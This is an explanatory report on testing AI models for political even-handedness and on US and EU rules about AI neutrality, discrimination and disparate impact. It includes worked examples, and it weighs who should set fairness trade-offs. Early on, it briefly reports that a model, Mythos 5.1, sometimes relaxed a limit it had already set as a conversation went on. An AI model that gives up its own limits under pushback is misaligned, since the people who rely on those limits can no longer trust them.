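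**Wording and language.** Amayuelas and colleagues also asked each model to write passages for a position, against it and neutrally. They then used a statistical measure to place the neutral passages on a line between the model's passages for and against. Of the variation in placement, 88% was among passages on the same topic, in the same language and from the same model. The researchers attribute this share to how they worded the request. Of the remaining variation, 62% involved language and only 12% the choice of model. They translated the prompts only once, so some of the language effect may come from the particular translations. Even so, someone who tests a model with one English prompt per topic can easily mistake an effect of wording for a property of the model.

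A test of political even-handedness should include long conversations. Anthropic graded one answer to one short prompt, but users argue back. In Anthropic's tests of harmful requests, reviewers saw Mythos 5.1 sometimes relax a limit it had already set as a conversation went on. Its political even-handedness may also weaken over twenty exchanges.

### Passing on symmetry and failing elsewhere

Suppose an assistant writes one essay for stricter gun laws and one against, both vivid, confident and full of invented statistics. The pair can pass a test of even-handedness because the essays are equally helpful and equally persuasive. The version of the rubric that Amayuelas and colleagues used lists evidence and persuasiveness as the criteria for an argument, and includes accuracy only for requests such as explanations and advice. A grader that doesn't check the statistics may even count them as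 strong evidence.

An honest assistant can also give one side less help because the evidence favours the other, as with the ten factual claims. Amayuelas and colleagues found that models were even-handed in only 60% to 75% of pairs on gender, immigration and climate change, compared with more than 82% on every other topic. In the pairs that failed, the models nearly always gave more help to the side in favour of the policy. On climate change, some of that gap could reflect the evidence and some could be political bias. The even-handedness score alone can't separate the two, so a tester has to check the facts as well.

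A stereotype test in Anthropic's system card scores accuracy and bias separately. One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks which was forgetful. The correct answer is "unknown" unless further details settle it. The bias score measures whether the model's mistakes lean towards stereotypes. A model that always answered "unknown" would show no bias, but it would get every question with a definite answer wrong. Political tests could use the same design for questions of fact.

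Symmetry also does not guarantee that both sides will approve. An assistant that answers every request for a political argument by saying the issue is complex treats the two sides identically. A lenient grader may pass it, but few people on either side will think it has represented them. Surveys can detect this. In Stray and colleagues' evaluation, answers that included arguments from both sides most often scored highest on approval. But the researchers chose 20 policy issues that depend on values, so their result does not show that readers would approve of accurate answers about disputed facts.

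### What a tester should report

A tester should report the results by topic and state which side each failure favoured, because an average score with no direction hides these differences. The tester should also report refusals separately for each side, and it helps to give the main score with and without them. *Poli-Bias* found that excluding refusals and rejected premises substantially reduced the measured bias of both Qwen models, which suggests that much of the bias came from differences in how readily the models engaged with each side.

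To interpret the score, readers need to know which model and standing instructions the tester used, since a business that builds on the same model may change those instructions. They also need to know the languages, the number of wordings per topic, the length of the conversations and the full grading instructions. At least two graders from different developers should mark the same answers, and people from both sides should check a sample, especially the pairs on which the graders disagree.

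An invented assistant might get the following results on a test in English that gives equal weight to 150 American topics. One grader passed 96% of the 1,350 pairs and another passed 90%. Of the 54 pairs the first grader failed, 40 favoured the left and 14 the right, and six of the nine pairs on immigration failed. The assistant refused 2% of requests from each side. Fact-checkers found errors in 3% of its left-leaning essays and 4% of its right-leaning ones. When it answered open questions, 61% of liberals and 48% of conservatives thought it had represented their view fairly. The developer could truthfully say that the assistant is about equally willing to help both sides, but conservatives could reasonably complain about its treatment of immigration and its answers to open questions.

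## Meeting government rules on neutrality and discrimination

The US government regulates the neutrality of AI mostly by setting conditions on the outputs of language models that its own agencies buy. Older civil rights laws cover what happens to people, including discrimination in hiring, housing and lending. Both sets of rules become relevant when a company changes a model's outputs to avoid discrimination claims, because federal officials now argue that doing this secretly can deceive customers.

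### Conditions for selling to federal agencies

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements in the model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgements or they are "readily accessible" to the user.

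The ban on encoded judgements covers only those a developer encodes "intentionally", so it is a rule about neutrality of intention. A developer whose model leans left only because of its training text has not broken it. A model's score for even-handedness therefore can't show on its own whether the developer broke the rule.

As with the ten factual claims, the two principles would conflict if neutrality meant agreeing equally often with each side. The order's wording does not require equal agreement, so a vendor has good reason to put accuracy first. But in the passage quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of a dogma and names no conservative idea. Officials could still apply the principle evenly, though vendors will probably take the example as a hint about which complaints to expect.

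The exception for prompted judgements is easy to apply. If an official asks for a speech against a wealth tax, the model may write a one-sided speech. The phrase "readily accessible" is less clear. It might cover any model whose leanings the developer publishes, or only a model that labels each slanted answer.

The budget office's memo M-26-04 doesn't resolve this, but it does tell agencies what evidence to collect. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, instructs them to request four things from anyone selling a language model:

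- an acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores
- tutorials or other resources that help people use the model properly
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it, including the model's standing instructions, its content filters and the results of bias tests, such as tests with paired political prompts. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, which would include a US state. Where practicable, agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

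The memo sets no pass mark for any test, so two agencies could reach different conclusions about the same model. It tells agencies to make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment. They can then terminate the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. One biased answer would not normally justify termination, because the memo ties termination to the refusal. The memo does not cover national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the same rules to those systems. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

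The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has since written a contract clause. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contracting officers could use the clause from the end of September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. After two rounds of public comment, the agency removed the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles". The contractor must instead use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to put accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first. A contractor can show what efforts it made, but it could never guarantee every answer.

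The clause still gives the government considerable discretion. Officials may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend use of the model at any time. A contractor has seven days to report any change that materially increases bias. If the government terminates an order for cause, the contractor is liable for the cost of decommissioning the model, up to 25% of the order's value.

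*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) collected reactions to the changes. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thought they reflected how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Her worry is reasonable, because officials disagree about whether the statement that humans cause most recent warming is fact or ideology.

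The Pentagon kept the language that the GSA mostly dropped. On 20 October 2026 its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, issued three templates for applying the "Unbiased AI Principles". According to Harper, one is for choosing which documents a purchase requires, one for telling vendors what to submit, and one for the contract itself. Compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the templates to the risk of the purchase. A vendor selling the same model to both could therefore promise a civilian agency reasonable efforts and promise the Army that it will follow the principles.

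### Undisclosed steering as deception

These conditions bind only companies that sell to the government. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy that would reach the rest of the market. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the commission applies it to AI in several steps, set out in Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026):

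1. AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems try to do what users ask, within the limits of the technology.
2. Consumers therefore expect a system to aim at truthful and accurate answers.
3. A company that steers the system towards some other objective without disclosing it may be deceiving them.
4. Wanting to comply with a state law is no defence.
5. A state law that requires such deception conflicts with federal law, which may override it.

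Ordinary mistakes, or hallucinations, do not count as steering, though a company could still get into trouble for misstating how often they happen. A company can also avoid deception by being open about its aims. The paragraph on state law in the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) requires the company to make clear that it puts other objectives ahead of the ones users would expect. According to Arnold & Porter, a disclosure "buried in terms of service" may not be enough.

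This theory resembles aim-relative neutrality, with the aim set by users' expectations. It works best for factual questions, and the commission's own example is a model that secretly distorts its answer to one. If someone asks whether the wealthy should pay more tax, there is no accurate answer for the company to distort. Arnold & Porter expects companies to object that "accuracy", "objectivity" and "best output" lack clear definitions. *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), by another law firm, ZwillGen, argues that the commission misunderstands both how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

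Other critics object to the government judging accuracy at all. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) argues that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Enforcing the policy could also raise problems under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Arnold & Porter expects companies to argue that designing a model involves editorial judgement. It thinks the commission would probably reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. That reply is convincing when a company has advertised its assistant as objective, but weaker when the commission infers a promise of objectivity merely because the company sells an assistant.

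The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal on 31 August 2026, and no final version appears to have followed. Even a final statement would mainly explain how the commission interprets an existing law. To win a case, the commission would still have to prove that a company was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them.

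### Colorado's revised law

When the FTC (2026) announced the proposal, it said that Colorado's AI law appears to coerce companies into altering their models' outputs. This criticism fits the state's original 2024 law better than its current one. The original law gave companies a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with SB 26-189, which removes that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

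The new law applies from 1 January 2027 to systems that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or public services. The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists the main duties. Developers must document a system's intended uses, types of training data and known limitations. Businesses using the system must tell people about it, and must explain its role within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone. That person can correct factual errors in the data and request a human review of the decision. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) adds that the right to correct errors does not cover predictions and scores. A job applicant could correct data that wrongly gives them someone else's criminal record, but would need the human review to challenge the score.

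None of these duties requires a developer to change a model's output. The commission's remaining objection, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), is that the law can make AI companies liable for discrimination arising from their customers' use of a system, which might encourage them to adjust its outputs. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* explains that when someone sues under the state's anti-discrimination laws, a court divides liability according to each company's fault, and a developer is not liable if the customer used the system for an unintended purpose. Companies cannot use a contract to shift liability for their own violations to the other party.

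A developer whose hiring tool is used as intended therefore has a reason to reduce disparities in its outputs. But the claims arise under anti-discrimination laws that predate SB 26-189 and apply to employers whether or not they use AI. The NFHA (2026), a fair housing organisation, argued in its comment to the commission that federal and state anti-discrimination laws have coexisted for years and that AI doesn't change this. If pressure to avoid discrimination claims were enough to override a state law, the commission's argument would threaten many state laws besides Colorado's rules on AI.

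General-purpose assistants may fall outside the law. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's bill *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) exempted chatbots that were not marketed or configured for consequential decisions, as long as their acceptable use policies forbade that use. Under this wording, a developer that advertised its assistant for screening résumés would lose the exemption.

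The attorney general published draft rules in October 2026 and said enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding and asked for at least twelve months to comply.

### Disparate impact since June 2026

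A practice has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but burdens one protected group more than another. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required some workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded Black workers more often than white ones. The Court held that the company could be liable even if it had not meant to discriminate.

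Congress wrote the rule into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

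The Justice Department now reads this test very narrowly. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026) concludes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race. Under the opinion, an employer needs to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

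The opinion relies partly on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a Supreme Court case about a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. White firefighters had done better than others on the exam, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Court held that discarding them was itself unlawful discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. A company that reworks a hiring model after seeing its results by race runs a similar risk.

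The opinion treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. This is in tension with the third step of the test, which penalises employers for refusing a practice with less disparate impact. An employer that adopts such a practice to reduce the impact seems to have the purpose that the opinion treats as discriminatory.

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the rule. The EEOC no longer investigates claims based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* says the commission will not bring such claims in any context. The commission argues that almost every practice affects some groups more than others. It quotes the law professor Gail Heriot, who offered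 to give $10,000 to charity if anyone could name a job qualification from a real case that had no disparate impact, and had not had to pay.

The law that courts apply has changed much less. AGG's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* points out that the opinion leaves Title VII and the Supreme Court's decisions in place, so workers can still sue. A developer who relied only on the agencies' new policies would ignore private lawsuits and state law.

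### The four-fifths calculation

In 1978 four federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' rule of thumb, the agencies generally treat a group's acceptance rate as evidence of disparate impact in hiring if it is less than four fifths of the rate for the most successful group. The Office of Legal Counsel describes the guidelines as still in effect, though it considers parts of them unlawful. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC planned to rescind its share of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, but that no final rule had appeared at the time of the report. The guidelines would continue to apply at the other agencies.

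The two-group example falls below the four-fifths line. Suppose the system predicts who would do a job badly, and the employer rejects everyone it flags. Half of group A's applicants and a fifth of group B's would do the job badly. When the predictive values are equal, the employer accepts 50% of group A and 80% of group B, a ratio of 0.625.

The table compares this result with four alternatives. In the last two, the employer raises the ratio to 0.8 by choosing people by lot.

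| Method | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Ratio | Good applicants rejected | Bad applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal predictive values | 50% | 80% | 0.625 | 140 | 140 |
| Equal error rates | 50% | 68% | 0.735 | 260 | 140 |
| Perfect prediction | 50% | 80% | 0.625 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept 140 more from group A | 64% | 80% | 0.8 | 112 | 252 |
| Reject 175 more from group B | 50% | 62.5% | 0.8 | 306 | 131 |

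A system that never made a mistake would still have a ratio of 0.625, because half of group A and four fifths of group B would do the job well. A low ratio is therefore not evidence that a system predicts badly. It also does not prove that the employer broke the law, because the employer could argue at the second step of the test that the system's predictions are related to the job.

Equalizing error rates raises the ratio to 0.735, which is still below four fifths, and does so only by rejecting another 120 good applicants from group B. An employer could reasonably argue that a method with so many extra mistakes is not an equally effective alternative.

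The last two methods meet the guideline, but an employer could not lawfully use them on racial groups. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. It is safer to look for another way of predicting performance that works as well and produces a smaller gap, though whether one exists depends on the data. For example, an employer might drop a requirement that excludes many people from one group but does little to predict job performance.

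The guideline's result also depends on comparing acceptance rates rather than rejection rates. If an employer rejected 5% of group A and 2% of group B, it would accept 95% and 98%. The ratio would be 0.97, which easily passes, but group A's applicants would still be two and a half times as likely to be rejected, as they are in the example.

### Whether a correction removes bias or adds it

If a vendor changed the model to accept more people from group A, the commission would suspect the vendor of adding bias, while civil rights groups might say the vendor was removing it. Who is right depends on whether the records are accurate, and the example's figures don't establish that.

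Suppose supervisors rated half of group A and a fifth of group B as bad workers, and the model learned from those ratings. If the ratings are correct, accepting another 140 people from group A at random gives the employer 112 more bad workers and 28 more good ones. An employer that paid for the best available predictions and was never told about the change has a legitimate complaint, so the commission has a strong case here.

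Now suppose that only a fifth of each group actually works badly, but supervisors also give bad ratings to 300 of the 800 good workers in group A. The share of bad ratings is still 50% in group A and 20% in group B. A model that predicted the ratings perfectly would reject those 300 people, and correcting it would make it more accurate about actual job performance, which is what the employer cares about. Accepting people by lottery would still be a crude correction, because it can't pick out the workers whom supervisors underrated.

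The National Consumer Law Center relies on something like the second case in its press release *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*. It says that more than a decade of work on evaluating AI systems contradicts the idea that addressing bias makes a system less accurate. It also accuses the commission of claiming that removing bias deceives consumers. That accusation goes too far, since the proposal targets undisclosed steering and lets companies avoid deception by telling the truth about their aims.

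The commission's example of improper steering is a developer who tries to correct supposed "historical injustices" in the facts. Here the commission assumes that the facts are right and the developer is wrong, but supervisors' ratings can be biased, just as arrest records can.

To determine which case it is in, a vendor needs evidence beyond the records, such as a measure of work that does not depend on supervisors' opinions, or a study of how supervisors rate identical work by people from different groups. Without such evidence, a vendor has little basis for claiming either that an adjustment removes bias or that the original scores were unbiased.

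The commission's theory can also be used against a vendor that doesn't adjust its scores. If a company sells its scores as predictions of job performance while knowing that the ratings behind them are unfair to group A, it has misled its customers about what the scores measure. The proposal focuses on deliberate steering, but Arnold & Porter notes that the commission has already brought cases over misleading claims about the accuracy of AI products.

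A vendor can reduce both risks by describing the outcome precisely. A buyer can check a description such as "the chance that a supervisor will rate this applicant unsatisfactory within a year," which doesn't imply that the rating will be fair. If the vendor has adjusted the scores, it should say so. Arnold & Porter thinks it is unclear whether a general statement that outputs comply with anti-discrimination law would satisfy the commission.

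This also bears on whether the commission could override state law. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), joined by eight other organisations, urged the commission to withdraw the proposal. According to Arnold & Porter, states could argue in court that a law requiring safeguards against discrimination does not require anyone to lie about them, so a company can obey the law and disclose what it did. The commission might answer that such laws still make secret distortion more likely, because some adjustments are hard to explain fully. In the example, the states have the better argument, because a vendor could explain the adjustment in a sentence.

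### The European Union's approach

The EU's AI Act treats bias mainly as a defect in data. Providers of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit scoring, must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

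An adjustment that the FTC might regard as steering could therefore be part of a provider's legal duty in Europe. A company selling the same hiring model in both markets could make the adjustment and disclose it to American customers. The Act has no numerical test like the four-fifths guideline, so the company would still have to decide how large a gap needs correcting. The Act also has no counterpart to the American demand for ideological neutrality.

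## Deciding who sets the trade-offs

The law leaves many of these choices open, such as how large a gap between groups may remain and which views on a wealth tax an assistant should include. The decision could fall to the developer, the organisation that deploys the system, the person using it, a legislature or regulator, or a panel drawn from the public or from the people affected. They differ in their right to decide for others, in what they know, and in whether anyone can hold them accountable for the result.

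### Developers and deployers

Developers currently make most of these choices for assistants, and the best argument for letting them is that they know the most about their models. They can see how a rule works across a huge number of conversations and whether training can get a model to follow it. Some also publish their rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a "public reference point" that people can use to criticise and help improve the company's approach.

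The main objection to letting developers set the trade-offs is that private companies would be deciding a public question. Voters can't remove a developer. A customer who dislikes one assistant's defaults can switch to another, but a defendant can't choose which company scores him. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, a summary of an experiment in public rule-writing, Anthropic acknowledges that a small number of developers mostly set the values of AI models and that the public has little say. OpenAI likewise wrote in a 2026 post about training models in beneficial traits that deciding which values AI should ultimately embody requires "societal deliberation and collective input". Both companies still write the rules for their own models. Developers are best placed to settle technical trade-offs where everyone shares the goal, such as whether a more flexible model is worth the extra computation,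 and to propose defaults that others can challenge.

The organisation deploying a system knows more than its developer about the effects of the system's mistakes. A hospital knows whether a false alarm leads to a second scan or to surgery. Raghavan's *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes a proposal to divide the work accordingly, with the developer making predictions as accurate as possible and the decision-maker pursuing equity in how it uses them. The deployer is also easier to hold to account, since a rejected job applicant usually knows which employer to sue.

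But a deployer's interests can differ from those of the people it judges. Suppose a bank loses $1,000 when a borrower defaults, and gives up $100 of profit when it refuses someone who would have repaid. If it counts only its own costs, it should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. If a wrong refusal also costs the applicant $400 and the bank counts that loss too, the threshold rises to 500/1,500, or about 33%. An applicant with a 20% risk gets the loan only if somebody makes the bank count her loss as well as its own. A deployer should set the threshold when it bears most of the cost of both kinds of mistake, as the shop testing light bulbs does.

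### Users

The person who will read an answer has the best claim to set its tone, length and detail. She knows why she is asking, and she is affected most if the answer doesn't suit her. The same is true if she wants to hear the strongest case for one side of a political question.

Her claim does not extend to mistakes that affect other people. When a manager uses an assistant to sort résumés, the applicants are the ones who lose interviews because of its mistakes. If the settings let the manager choose between equal selection rates and equal error rates, she would be choosing for people who cannot see the settings and may not know that an assistant read their applications.

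Letting users choose their own settings also doesn't settle which defaults should apply to people who never change them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) acknowledges that a model's defaults are "powerful", even though the company also invests in personalisation.

### Legislatures and regulators

A legislature has the strongest claim to decide how a bail system treats people, because defendants cannot opt out, the state jails them, and voters can replace the legislators who wrote the rule. Raghavan points out that political debate over the government's own decisions can go through a democratic process, whereas it is less clear how a for-profit company should assess and remedy inequality. A company may also lack the expertise or the incentive to try. After hearing from defendants and crime victims, legislators could set by statute the level of risk above which a court may detain someone.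 Legislators usually understand the system less well than its developer and take longer to correct a mistake, so statutes are better suited to setting limits and priorities than to specifying technical settings.

Civil liberties groups object when the government chooses what an assistant may tell people, as Noble and Tsukayama did when they warned against making the government the arbiter of truth. An official who can punish inaccurate answers also gets to decide which answers are accurate, including answers about the official's own government. A government with power over every assistant could deliberately make them all refuse to say who won the 2020 election, as the America.gov chatbot did, perhaps by accident.

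This objection is much weaker against rules on error rates. A law capping the gap in false positive rates between two groups of defendants would not dictate what anyone says, though officials would still control the arrest records that courts used to measure the gap.

The objection doesn't show that companies should decide, either. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works on public participation in AI, expects generative AI to shape how people work, communicate and interact on a mass scale. If it does, keeping the government out would leave that influence with a few firms. CIP considers public input into models' behaviour crucial for this reason.

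### Panels of the public

In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) and Anthropic tested whether the public could write an assistant's rules, an experiment described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative of the population by age, gender, income and region, who contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. After moderation, 275 statements remained. The researchers turned those with the broadest support into a constitution, a written list of principles for training a model. They then trained one model on it and another, in the same way, on Anthropic's own constitution.

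About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and included an instruction to be "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic". The model trained on it showed less bias than the other model on all nine dimensions of a stereotype test and did about as well in language and mathematics. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

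The public constitution made less difference on political opinions. The model trained on it more often declined to give an opinion, but both models still reflected liberal views better than conservative ones, to about the same degree. The participants had asked for impartiality, but writing it into the constitution did not remove the liberal lean.

Huang and colleagues also found little polarisation. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed differed by 75 percentage points. That is encouraging, but it is easy to agree that an AI should be respectful. Participants did not have to choose between calibration and equal error rates, or say how much accuracy they would give up for either. A panel like this can set broad principles for an assistant's defaults, but a court could not use its votes to decide where to put a threshold.

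In 2025, OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries each rank four possible answers to between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. One of its models then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The model had already been trained on human preference data, so the Spec may not fully explain the agreement. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Because politics was one of these areas, the high average is weak evidence for a claim of political neutrality.

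OpenAI consulted the participants but made the final decisions itself. After an internal review, it adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred some and rejected others. It had a fair reason to review them, because a person judging one conversation cannot see whether a permissive rule would allow manipulation on a mass scale. But the participants had judged each case without weighing one principle against another, and OpenAI did not check the final proposals with them.

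A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), released around 15,000 criteria that the participants had written or rated for answers to 986 prompts. Many of the criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one rules out religious commentary and another requires relevant Islamic context. A shorter version has up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, but the researchers warn that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

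The shorter version can also hide a contested judgement. In one invented request, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The list for this prompt requires the assistant to use a neutral tone, avoid personal opinions, and affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people hold that view, but some religious parents would say an assistant that affirmed it had taken a side.

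Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the answer that scored better on the criteria in a little over 60% of comparisons, where guessing would have matched their choice half the time. The scores agreed with the crowd's combined ranking more often, in about 75% of comparisons. A default that suits a panel as a whole will therefore still be wrong for many of its members.

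### People the decisions affect

People subject to a system's decisions know how its mistakes affect them, and they care about things that experts may not think to measure. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people with no AI training to write their own fairness criteria for a credit-rating model. Twelve of them had obtained a loan. In sessions of about 95 minutes, each person described what fairness meant to them, then turned the description into a testable rule with help from a researcher and a purpose-built program.

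They produced 47 criteria. Fifteen used a standard fairness metric unchanged, eight combined several metrics, and six were new measures of the model's results. The other 18 governed how the model reached its decisions, most often by banning certain facts from its training. Of the 15 that used a standard metric, 13 compared groups that the law does not specifically protect, such as unskilled workers and everyone else. An auditor who checked only race, sex and age would have missed these.

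Some of the criteria would be hard to meet. One participant required that changing an applicant's gender never change the result, and that men and women receive good ratings equally often. A model that ignores gender meets the first requirement but will usually fail the second if men's and women's finances differ. But many participants recognised that they might not get everything they wanted. Thirteen of them ranked or grouped their criteria by priority, and eleven of those allowed some criteria to fail.

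Eighteen volunteers recruited through one university cannot represent all borrowers. People affected by a decision also have a personal interest in the outcome, and a panel of the most obviously affected people may leave out others, such as borrowers who pay higher interest because the bank made more bad loans. Such panels are most useful early on, for deciding which harms and groups to measure. They have a weaker claim to set the final threshold alone.

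### Surveys of which criterion people prefer

A designer could instead ask many people which fairness criterion they prefer and adopt the most popular one. But which criterion is most popular changes with the setting and with what researchers tell people.

*Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019) found that equal selection rates matched far more people's choices than any other fairness definition tested. Online workers saw pairs of algorithms, with their predictions for ten imaginary people and the true outcomes, and chose the more discriminatory algorithm in each pair. Equal selection rates matched the choices of 80% of 100 people when the algorithms predicted crime, and 73% of 100 when they predicted skin cancer. The researchers had expected equal error rates to be the best match for crime and equal accuracy for cancer.

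However, the two algorithms in each pair were always equally accurate, so people never had to give up accuracy for equality. In a separate question, they chose between an algorithm that was right 94% of the time but did ten points worse for women than for men, one that was right 86% of the time for both, and one in between. They gave accuracy more weight for skin cancer than for flu.

*Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) found nearly the opposite preference in a survey where participants compared a model with surgeons' decisions. For racial groups, their answers implied a weight of 0.44 on equal errors, 0.42 on predictions meaning the same thing for each group, and only 0.14 on equal predictions overall. Reporting only the most popular metric can also hide disagreement. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) sorted people's preferences about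 a job-matching system into five clusters. Two showed no particular preference among the fairness metrics, and only one tended to prioritize disparate impact.

People may also want more than one fairness criterion in a single setting. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked 26 people without AI expertise to choose which applicant characteristics to check in a credit-rating model and which fairness metric to use for each. The participants tailored their metrics to the context and even preferred to design their own criteria, whereas experts often apply one metric to every characteristic.

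*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that information affects what people judge to be fair, because the same 85 people answered every version of the question. They rated models for detecting cancer in patients of two races. In one version, a model trained only on race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on race B was 78% accurate. The participants then rated three combined models: one with 88% accuracy for both races, one with 83% for both, and one that kept the gap. Participants preferred equal accuracy when they knew nothing about the separate models or knew that these did equally well, but when the separate models differed by ten points, they tended to rate the model that kept the gap fairest.

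That preference is hard to defend, since raising race B to 88% would take nothing away from race A. The statistical evidence that people ranked the gap above this option is also fairly weak. Tong and colleagues suggest that people treated the original figures as a reference point. If so, the survey partly recorded a reaction to the numbers people saw first. Most participants had technical backgrounds, so the wider public may answer differently. A designer can use surveys like these to learn that people will find a criterion unfair, but the results are too sensitive to presentation for her to choose a criterion based on them.

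### Whether a fair procedure is enough

Philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that people can align AI with values without first settling which values are correct. As Huang and colleagues summarise his view, the task is to identify principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than to find "the true moral theory and then program it in machines". The way to find these principles is a fair procedure, one that gives no party an arbitrary advantage. People who dislike the result may still accept it, much as voters accept a government they voted against. On this view, a developer needs a way of choosing between equal error rates and calibration that people on both sides can accept, but does not have to prove that equal error rates matter more.

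Choosing a procedure is also a value choice. For the public constitution, the researchers decided that the relevant public was American adults, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. They wrote 21 example statements to start the discussion, and moderators decided which of the participants' statements to keep. The researchers also had to decide how much support a statement needed. They kept enough statements to match the 95 ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, though they admit that there was no single correct cut-off.

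How the researchers measured support also mattered. An algorithm sorted the participants into two opinion groups, and the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed with a statement by the share of the other. If one group has 900 people and the other has 100, a statement supported by 95% of the large group and 60% of the small one has 91.5% support overall but scores only 0.57. A statement supported by 86% of each group scores about 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the less popular statement would enter the constitution. This rule stops a large group from simply outvoting a small one, which is a reasonable aim, but someone who believes in majority rule would object to it.

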